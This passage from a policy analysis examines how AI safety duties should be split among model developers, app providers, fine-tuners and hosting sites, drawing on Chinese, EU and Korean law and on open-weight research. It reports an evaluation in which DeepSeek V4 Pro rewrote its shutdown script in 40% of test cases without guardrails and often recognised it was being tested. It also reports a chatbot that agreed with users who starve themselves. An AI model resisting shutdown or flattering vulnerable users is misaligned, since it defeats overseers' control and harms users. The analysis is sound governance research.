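Applying this principle to a duty means asking who has the information it requires, or could easily get it, and who has the power to act on that information. A company that has both gets the duty. If one company has the information and another has the power, the one with the power gets the duty and the other must share what it knows. If nobody will be able to act by the time the harm appears, the duty goes to the last company that had that power.

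| Duty | Who has the information | Who has the power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new model for dangerous abilities | Alder | Alder | Alder |
| Check users' ages and help a suicidal user | Birch | Birch | Birch |
| Correct a fault in the weights behind the API | Birch, from its conversations | Alder | Alder, after a report from Birch |
| Warn other apps on the API about the fault | Alder, once Birch has reported it | Alder | Alder |
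| Limit what an agent can do with email and a browser | Birch knows the tools, Alder the model's weaknesses | Birch | Birch, with warnings from Alder |
| Recheck the model's refusals after fine-tuning | Cedar, if it has good test questions | Cedar | Cedar, with questions from Alder |
| Confirm that an app's operator has filed | The app store, from official lists | The app store | The app store |
| Take down a copy with its refusals removed | Whoever recognises the copy | The hosting site | The hosting site, after a notice |
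| Prevent misuse of a copy on a private computer | Nobody but the user | Nobody, after the download | Alder, before it publishes the weights |

Without the words "could cheaply get it", Birch could escape a duty by keeping no logs, and Alder could escape one by not running a test whose result it feared.

The fault in Alder's weights made Birch's chatbot agree with users who were starving themselves. Under a divided scheme, Birch would send Alder a description of the fault and some examples, with personal details removed. Alder would correct the model and, until the correction was ready, tell its other customers what to filter. A second companion app might then avoid the fault without learning of it from its own users.

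The duty in Cedar's row is harder to carry out. Cedar has both the original weights and its fine-tuned version, so it can compare them, but a small tutoring company may not know which questions to ask. Alder could supply its own test questions, but some concern weapons, and a published test is easy to train for. Alder might therefore reasonably share only part of the set or ask Cedar to sign a confidentiality agreement. A law that only required Alder to share its safety tests would leave the two companies to argue over how much to share and on what terms.

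Under the last row, Alder must consider misuse before publishing the model, but whether it may publish remains open. How much Alder must do depends on how well the safeguards still work after someone downloads the model.

### China's framework for the whole chain

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is a detailed official Chinese version of this approach. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards and guidance behind the CAC's rules. It drafted the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

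One of the framework's principles is to clarify the separate safety responsibilities of model and algorithm developers, service providers and users. Its practical guidance has four parts: developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, operating applications, and using them. Alder would look mainly to the first part and Birch to the second and third.

TC260 arrived at this arrangement in stages. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gave separate guidance to developers, service providers, users in important fields and the general public. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, organized the guidance by stage of work instead. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in that version. They include a way to restore an earlier version of a model during development,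 checks on third-party tools before deployment, logs and watermarks during operation, and advice to users about entering sensitive data.

Sorting by stage suits firms with mixed roles. Under version 1.0, Cedar would first have had to decide whether fine-tuning made it a developer. Under the later versions, it can follow the development guidance for its training and the operating guidance for its service. But guidance for an activity does not identify who must act when two companies share that activity, as Alder and Birch do when they both filter the same conversation.

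According to TC260, the developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders have trouble auditing them, users cannot adjust them, and they may work poorly in a particular setting. TC260 also says that an open-source model's safeguards can be removed and that its developer cannot repair copies of it. This supports dividing duties, because a closed model's developer needs information about the setting from the app company, and an open model's developer needs help from whoever runs each copy.

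Version 2.0 had already described the risk that criminals would use open-source models to train malicious ones, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call its technical countermeasure unsatisfying because it was only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Some of this work remains undone. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei (王志伟), an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, describes an urgent need for regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Cedar could not easily run any of these tests by itself.

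The new version gives much more space to agents, with a separate appendix on managing their risks. TC260 groups these risks under identity and permissions, planning, the use of outside tools, and memory. If Birch builds an agent on Alder's model, the test above would give Birch most of the duties, since Birch decides which accounts the agent can access and what it remembers. Alder would be responsible if the agent misunderstood its instructions because of a weakness in the model. If an attacker has tampered with a tool, the chain also includes the tool's maker, which may be a company that neither Birch nor Alder has dealt with directly.

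The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow in overseeing AI products. Earlier versions led to firmer rules. Four months after version 1.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards have since taken effect. But until a regulator turns the relevant guidance into a rule, Alder faces no penalty under the framework for ignoring Birch's report about starving users.

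### Layers and roles in Chinese legal scholarship

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a law professor at the same university, made an influential argument for dividing duties in 2023, the year of the Interim Measures. She argued that generative AI does not fit the older Chinese categories of technical supporter, service provider and content producer, since a single model can perform all of these functions. She proposed that the law instead regulate the model itself, with rules for three layers: foundation models, specialised models and service applications.

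In the running example, Alder makes the foundation model, Cedar's fine-tuned tutor is a specialised model, and Birch runs a service application. Zhang favoured rules that would help foundation models develop, because many other businesses would depend on them. Rules for specialised models would vary by field and risk, while rules for services would focus on content. Alder would therefore not have to answer for every conversation on Birch's app. The approach is less suited to frontier risks, which appear in foundation models, the layer Zhang wanted to regulate most lightly.

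Three groups of Chinese scholars have since drafted complete AI laws, and all three separate developers from providers.

The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences sets some duties for both developers and providers, then separate duties for each. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* highlights its proposals for a dedicated AI regulator, special obligations for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities. A company would need a licence both to develop and to offer products or services on a "negative list". Alder might therefore need permission before it had a public service, which the Interim Measures do not require.

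Zhang helped lead the 2024 draft from the China University of Political Science and Law. It also distinguishes developers, providers and users, but it adds a category of "critical AI" that includes foundation models above certain levels of computing power, parameters or use. Developers and providers of critical AI would both have extra safety duties, so the draft is stricter on the largest models than Zhang's 2023 article.

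Scholars at Nanjing University released the third draft in April 2026. AI Safety China reports that it sets separate obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users, a finer division than in the other two drafts. It is also shorter, at 13 pages against about 30 for each of the others. Its lead author, Chen Kun (陈坤), favours a basic law with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft therefore leaves the details to later rules, and is clearer about who the parties are than about what each must do.

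The legislature has not adopted any of these drafts. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared by mid-2026, according to the Legal 500 guide. China has preferred what the guide calls a "small-incision" approach, with a separate rule for each technology or use. Two articles in state media defended this preference in April 2026, and one argued that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe".

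In November, an official of China's economic planning agency described plans for laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and for safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, found no timetable or text for these measures. The plan would extend the rules to more of the chain, but it sounds more like several additional targeted measures than the single law the scholars have proposed.

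### What the EU requires companies to tell each other

EU law already requires model providers to pass information along the chain. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, Alder must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own obligations. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and size, forms of input and output, licence, integration instructions, and information about its training data.

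Most of that list would help Birch's engineers connect the model to an app. The list does not expressly include safety test results or known failures, such as a tendency to agree with users in distress. Birch could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without this information, and the general wording supports that argument. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must also answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. That is far too slow when a company's users are in danger, though it is quick enough for a company choosing a model.

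Information also flows mainly down the chain. The Act places no general duty on Birch to tell Alder about faults in the model, although organisations that use high-risk systems must report risks and serious incidents to the system's provider. Because developers of most open-source models are exempt from the duty to inform, a company like Cedar often has no right to documentation, even though it changes the model more than Birch does.

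Article 25 separately moves duties to whoever changes what a system is for. Suppose Cedar sells its tutor only for explaining homework, and a school starts using it to mark exams. Marking is a high-risk use under the Act, so the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must manage risks, keep technical documentation and have the system assessed. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one, although a contract can allocate the duties differently if only the name has changed. These duties apply from December 2027, with the rest of the high-risk rules.

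The rule makes sense because Cedar did not choose the new use and may not know about it. But the school lacks the knowledge and staff to do a provider's job, so Article 25 requires Cedar to give it information and reasonable technical access. Cedar can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that its tutor must not be turned into a high-risk system. A school that read those terms would probably go back to marking exams by hand, and this deterrent may be the rule's most useful effect.

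### South Korea's two kinds of business

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines two kinds of AI business. The first develops AI and provides it to others, and the second uses a developer's AI to offer products or services. Alder is the first kind and Birch is the second, while Cedar, which retrains a model and runs a service, could be both. Ordinary users of the service are in neither group.

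The Act divides duties less completely than its definitions suggest, because it places most of its main duties on "AI business operators", a term that includes both groups. These include the duty to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI. Official guidance assigns that duty to the business that deals directly with the user, so Birch must give the notice. For "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, operators must have a plan for managing risks, provide for human supervision and keep records of what they have done.

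The Act also has a computing threshold for safety duties, which the presidential decree sets at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California. The duties apply only if a system above the threshold also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its operator must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Alder's current model would again fall under the threshold, but its next one would exceed it and probably meet the other criteria too.

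The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea shows that a legislature can define roles and set a threshold for powerful models in one statute, but it is too early to tell whether companies will carry out their separate duties.

### Gaps, repeated work and one-sided contracts

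Critics of divided duties worry most about gaps. Imagine that Alder's engineers assume any app for teenagers will have its own self-harm filter, while Birch's engineers assume that Alder's trained refusals are good enough. Each company acts sensibly given its assumption, but nobody has tested the model and the app together. If the law made one company responsible for everything, that company at least couldn't rely on another to handle the risk.

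A legislature can reduce this danger by naming one company for each duty and a default company for anything the list omits. The service provider is the natural default for harm to its own users, and the developer for dangers that exist before there is a service. For the worst harms, it makes sense to have both companies check. But a default brings back part of the original problem, because the service provider may have to answer for something that only the developer can repair. The provider then needs a right to information and to a timely repair, which the Interim Measures do not give it.

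Overlapping checks cost money, and the expense is hardest on small companies. If a hundred companies' apps call the same unmodified model, there is little point in each company putting the same 2,000 questions to it. China's registration route avoids this by letting an app rely on the model's filing. South Korea's decree has a similar rule for high-impact AI. A business that uses a system without significantly changing its functions counts as having taken the required measures if the developer has taken them. Such rules work only while the product stays close to what the developer tested. Birch could rely on Alder's test of the model's refusals, but it would still have to test the companion's personality, which Alder has never seen.

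Contracts can undo a careful division of duties. Alder offers the same standard terms to thousands of customers, and Birch can either accept them or find another model. Those terms might make Birch promise to prevent all harmful output and cover any losses Alder suffers. The law would still require Alder to test its model, but Alder would have less reason to do it well because Birch would bear much of the cost of a failure.

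The European Parliament anticipated this problem for high-risk systems. In 2023 it proposed that a small company should not be bound by unfair terms that a supplier of AI tools or components imposes on it. The final Act omitted the proposal. Article 25 instead requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out in writing what information and technical help the suppliers will give, and lets the AI Office recommend voluntary model terms. This helps a company that can bargain, but Birch's companion is probably not a high-risk system anyway.

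A stronger rule would let companies decide by contract who pays for a failure, but not who carries out a safety duty. Alder and Birch could share losses or buy insurance, but Alder could not hand Birch the job of checking Alder's training data, because signing a contract would not let Birch see that data.

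## Whether safeguards hold once a model can be downloaded

Alder can enforce its contract with Birch to some extent because Birch depends on Alder's API, and Alder can cut off access if Birch breaks the terms. Alder has no such leverage over Cedar or anyone else with a copy of the weights, because they need nothing more from Alder. If Alder's protections still work in a downloaded copy, a law can treat publication as one more way of offering a model and concentrate on the services that people build with it. If they don't, the last reliable chance to prevent misuse comes before Alder publishes the weights, and a law that applies only once there is a public service would miss it.

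### What a download leaves behind

When Cedar downloads the weights, Alder's filters and account bans don't apply to Cedar's copy. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them. Any fix Alder makes later reaches only the copies whose owners install it.

The same independence from the developer makes open weights attractive. A hospital can run its own copy without sending patient records to the developer, and nobody can withdraw or alter the model it relies on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, lists these among the benefits of open weights and adds that some safety research is only possible with access to the weights.

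### A DeepSeek model with and without its guardrails

Testing the same model with and without safeguards outside the model gives some idea of how much protection a downloaded copy lacks. The safety organisation Concordia AI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek released in August 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results, and the fee did not depend on them.

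Concordia AI ran 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model could do, 13 what it tended to do, and seven how well it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. They covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Some of the loss-of-control tests gave the model a chance to avoid being switched off. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

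The shutdown figures may not reflect real use, because the model often recognised that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests. The testers also reached it through an API and did not change its weights, so the 40% describes an unmodified model without filters, such as Cedar might run, not one trained to misbehave.

Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. The gap between 12% and 40% is some evidence that it could, since whoever downloads a model decides whether to rebuild the filters. But it isn't strong evidence of danger, because Concordia AI found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, and Cedar could still switch off the server.

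### Kimi K3 and the closing gap

Losing the filters matters less if the hosted model would already help attackers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Four days before the weights were released, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their findings on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

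*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

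The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's success shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

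Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, but the public versions keep them. The assessment provides little evidence about which protections a download removes, because Kimi K3 already complied while Moonshot was hosting it. A duty on Moonshot as a service provider could have required filters on the hosted version, but after 27 July they would not have covered anyone who had their own copy.

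Closed models give defenders some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. These figures may not predict the next gap. Two closed models made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026, and UK AISI does not assume that open models will match them as quickly.

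### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Further training can undo a model's refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protection survives when someone modifies the model.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on either ordinary data or data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their full filter has two stages. A keyword search lets through more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier model then picks out which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged.

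The team then tested the models on biology that is related to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself. In one question format, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their performance on unrelated subjects did not decline. To imitate an attacker, the team trained them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training run. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so a firm like Cedar would be unlikely to undo this safeguard by accident.

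Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the conversation, as a search tool might. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood further training and supplied documents together. The tests also used only small models that had not learned to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they used a modest amount of training in absolute terms, and think an attacker may find it harder to get good data than to pay for the computing.

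They also suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for behaviour, because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents. If so, filtering would do little to solve either of the earlier problems. Rewriting a shutdown script is a behaviour, and skill at attacking software probably grows out of ordinary programming knowledge, which no developer would want to remove.

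Later experiments have strengthened the case for acting early in training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that the method became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed learning of the filtered subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text and also trained their model away from the subject while it learned everything else. At one billion parameters, restoring the model's grasp of medical writing took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

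None of these language models was close to the size of Alder's. Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, for instance, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models.

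Only the developer can filter the training data, and only before or during the main training run. Filtering is unlikely to be a serious computing burden. Alder's model has about 72 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, but filtering a given text takes the same compute whatever the size of the model, so it would take roughly 0.01% of Alder's training compute. Knowing what to remove is harder because, as Tse and colleagues note, researchers have not yet established which training material produces which abilities. A regulator could therefore require Alder to filter its data and test the result, but could not yet prescribe a filter that was sure to work.

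### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that treats hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions. A model approved for DeepSeek's website and API does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

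In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on that channel reduce the risk enough. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), if DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it repeats the tests with the service's filters switched off. It then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. The result places the model in one of three tiers, which *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes in detail.

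| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier group | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
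| L3 | Level with or above the frontier group | The same analysis, showing a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model.

Suppose Alder adopted this policy. Its model is behind the best open-weight models in biology. In cyberattacks, it is ahead of them but behind the leading American models. The model is L1 for biology and L2 for cyberattacks, so Alder would have to meet the L2 conditions before publishing it, even if its overall ranking was unimpressive.

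Comparing a model with those already available makes sense because attackers gain little from a model weaker than ones they can already download. But the baseline rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. If Moonshot released a much more dangerous model without similar checks, DeepSeek could then place a slightly weaker one in L1. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this, though somebody would have to decide where to set it.

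The tiers also depend mainly on ability. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested. The model, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of cases, would therefore probably be in L1, and DeepSeek would have to catch this behavior through its separate tests of the model's tendencies.

Outsiders will struggle to check DeepSeek's decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. It does promise to summarise its test results and explain its decision whenever it releases a model. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product. However, Chinese law does not require DeepSeek to keep its own policy if a competitor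 starts winning customers with riskier releases.

### Chinese proposals to restrict weights, and the case against them

Some Chinese scholars would give the government a say in these decisions. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing (陈兵) of Nankai University made in May 2026 at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Under the proposal, developers of basic open-source technology would complete a filing, while strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not open core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

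Chen's proposal, like DeepSeek's policy, sorts models into tiers by how much harm they could do, but it also considers how important the technology is to the country. A harmless model that was exceptionally good at designing computer chips might still belong in Chen's top tier, because publishing it would help foreign competitors. A government that adopted this scheme would need to say whether it was restricting a model for safety or for competitive advantage, because the two reasons require different evidence.

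Huang Li (黄丽) proposes a negative list that would bar developers from publishing weights that someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find weaknesses in computer systems. The weapons clause describes a fairly specific ability that a regulator could test for. The computer systems clause, read literally, would cover almost any good programming model, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would need a threshold.

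The economic case for publishing weights begins with China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as the United States. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers around the world can improve it and run it on their own hardware, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it directly. A product director at the developer Zhipu (Z.ai) says that American customers will not accept a Chinese company's API, and that publishing weights is therefore the only way into that market.

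The other argument is about sovereignty. A ministry that holds a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off its access. The American restrictions that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 made the risk of losing access easy to imagine. The scholar Gu Lingyun (辜凌云) has called open weights digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. But Gu warned that once people have modified the weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can tell where they are.

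The sovereignty argument gives Beijing a reason to ensure that ministries and banks have the weights, but a developer could license the weights to them privately. Only the economic argument depends on publication, because it relies on strangers adopting and improving the model. The economic argument also applies to less dangerous models, so a government could restrict a few releases and keep most of the benefit, provided that customers did not start to doubt that future models would be available.

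### Why Beijing has not restricted releases

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights if it wanted to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, offers four hypotheses about why it has not:

- **Political control.** Officials probably do not expect dissidents to use open models to threaten Communist Party rule, because people in China still have to communicate over closely monitored networks.
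- **Cyberattacks.** These could eventually lead to restrictions, but China was already vulnerable to foreign states. A new model makes an attacker much more dangerous only if the attacker also has the skill and resources to use it.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A frightening demonstration might change officials' minds. They might also decide that data filtering and trained refusals were enough.
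- **Following behind.** Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, so officials may expect the Americans to run into new dangers first and leave China time to react.

The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports the last hypothesis, since the models were American and Chinese officials could read about it. But a six-month lead helps only if the danger becomes visible in that time. An American developer that hosts its model can stop many attackers with filters and account bans, so its experience may not show what those attackers would do with their own copy.

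Webster also warns against assuming that companies will publish everything unless the government stops them. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, probably for business reasons, and then returned to publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. Its release choices are therefore a poor substitute for a rule, whether regulators want weights published or withheld.

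### Whether expensive hardware limits misuse

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models.

Running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, about as much as the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and processing requests takes additional memory.

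Attackers without the hardware to run a large model can rent access to one on someone else's machines. UK AISI calculated what one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost at the developers' advertised prices. The figure was about $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices are low partly because many customers share the hardware, so they do not show what a private copy would cost. An attacker who rents a model also depends on a host that could keep logs and refuse service. Expensive hardware therefore makes duties on hosts more useful for the largest models, because it pushes some attackers toward hosted services.

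The argument is much weaker for small models. By early 2026 people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. In early December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, listed in the news listings of TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The model has 35 billion parameters, as its name indicates. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. Modifying a small model also takes little computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, each simulated attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 17 hours on two chips.

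A small model that can run on a home computer is usually less capable than a large one, so it is not necessarily a serious weapon. The risk depends on how much of a large model's dangerous ability remains after someone distils or compresses it, and the Kimi K3 assessment tested only the full model. A regulator that relies on hardware costs to limit access should therefore ask for tests of the smaller versions too. Otherwise a developer could publish a family of models after testing only the one that few people can run.

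### What would settle the question

A safeguard that survives modification would greatly weaken the case for restricting weights. To show convincingly that a safeguard can do this, a developer would need to give independent testers a frontier-size model, a realistic budget, and permission both to retrain the model and to supply it with documents. Combining those two methods defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. If a model passed such a test, a regulator could allow its publication and leave most other duties to the services that use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists tamper resistance, and evaluation under realistic tampering, among the field's open problems.

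Good data on misuse could also resolve the question. For each serious attack, investigators would need to establish whether the attacker used a downloaded model, whether someone had removed its refusals, and whether a hosted model or an ordinary tool would have worked just as well. The case for a duty before publication would be very strong if open weights had made several serious attacks possible. If they rarely made a difference, restricting them would give up large benefits to prevent very little harm.

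Such data will be slow to arrive, because private copies send no logs and successful attackers seldom explain their methods. In the meantime, a government that wrongly delays a model can allow its release a few months later, at some loss to the developer and its customers, but it cannot reverse a release it wrongly allowed. This difference justifies stricter checks on a model that would be more dangerous than anything already available for download, and much lighter checks on the many models that would not be.

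## Who can see a danger and who can stop it

Tests before release miss some problems. More than two months after the app opened, Birch's staff noticed in users' conversations that Alder's model was agreeing with people who were starving themselves. Nobody at Alder had known it would do this. A law on this kind of harm has to settle who should have noticed it and who should then have acted.

### The cheapest preventer

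Economists who study accident law would give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a party lawyers now call the "cheapest cost avoider". Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It aims to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A precaution's cost includes any useful activity it prevents, as well as the money spent on it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chatbot's bad advice on eating does €2 million of harm a year. Birch could prevent three quarters of it with a filter and extra monitoring staff, for €150,000. Alder could prevent the same amount by training its model to avoid the subject of diet, for €400,000, but nurses, athletes and dieticians would then lose €3 million worth of help. Birch's precaution would produce a net gain of €1.35 million and Alder's a net loss of €1.9 million, so the duty belongs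 with Birch.

The answer changes if the danger is the model's ability to break into hospital software. Alder can test for that once, for perhaps €2 million. If 300 companies that use the API each ran a smaller test for €50,000, they would spend €15 million in total and probably learn less. If someone uploads an image model tuned to produce nudes of one actress, the hosting site can delete it in a few minutes, while the developer of the original model can do almost nothing.

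It may also be worth having one company's precaution on top of another's. If Alder's refusals miss 10% of dangerous requests and Birch's filter misses 20%, only 2% get past both, provided the two fail independently. They often won't, since a disguised request may fool both. Even so, a second layer can be worth its cost when the harm is serious, and a regulator who looks only for the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply would overlook this.

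The companies probably can't sort this out themselves. In principle, if the law gave Alder the duty and Birch could do the job for less, Alder could pay Birch to do it. Ronald Coase made the general point in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), but it holds only if bargaining takes little time and money. Alder would have to bargain with thousands of customers, and the people who get hurt usually have no part in the contract.

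A company can only prevent dangers it knows about. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a danger may stay hidden from the firm using an AI system: a supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier doesn't know of it either, or it arises only when several companies' technologies interact. In the last case, there is no cheapest preventer yet, because nobody has found the danger. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), a later article by Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, offers a more useful version of the test here. It would put the cost of accidents on whoever is best able to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act, which gives that company a reason to look for dangers it doesn't yet know about.

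### What each party can see, change and stop

The table applies this to the companies in the chain. The speeds are rough estimates for a competent firm that has already decided to act.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can change | What it can stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, for a model behind its API | Training data, test results, and customers' requests if it keeps logs | The weights and its own filters | One customer's access, or the whole API | Hours to block, weeks to retrain |
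| Developer, for a downloaded model | Training data, test results and public reports of misuse | Future versions | Nothing on existing copies | Only before release |
| Service provider | Conversations, accounts and complaints | Instructions, filters, tools and age checks; also the weights, if it runs its own copy | A user, a feature or the whole service | Minutes to days |
| App store | The operator's documents, reviews and complaints | Its conditions for listing | New installations | Hours to remove, days to review |
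| Model-hosting site | Files, descriptions, download counts and reports | Its conditions for access | New downloads from its own site | Minutes, once it recognises the file |

Finding the problem usually takes much longer than acting on it. Birch added its filter on the day its staff noticed the fault, but the fault had been there since launch. Birch could shorten that delay by having people read more conversations, but these are intimate, and many are with teenagers. Software could flag the worrying ones, but it would raise false alarms, and a company would be analysing every private exchange. A duty to notice everything would therefore harm the users it protects, and that harm belongs in Calabresi's total along with the wages of the monitoring staff.

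### The Ultraman rulings

Chinese courts had to divide responsibility between such companies in two copyright cases about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The harm in these cases is easier to spot than a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager, because anyone can recognise a copied picture and the copyright owner has a commercial reason to look for it. The cases are still useful here because the courts had to work out which company controlled what.

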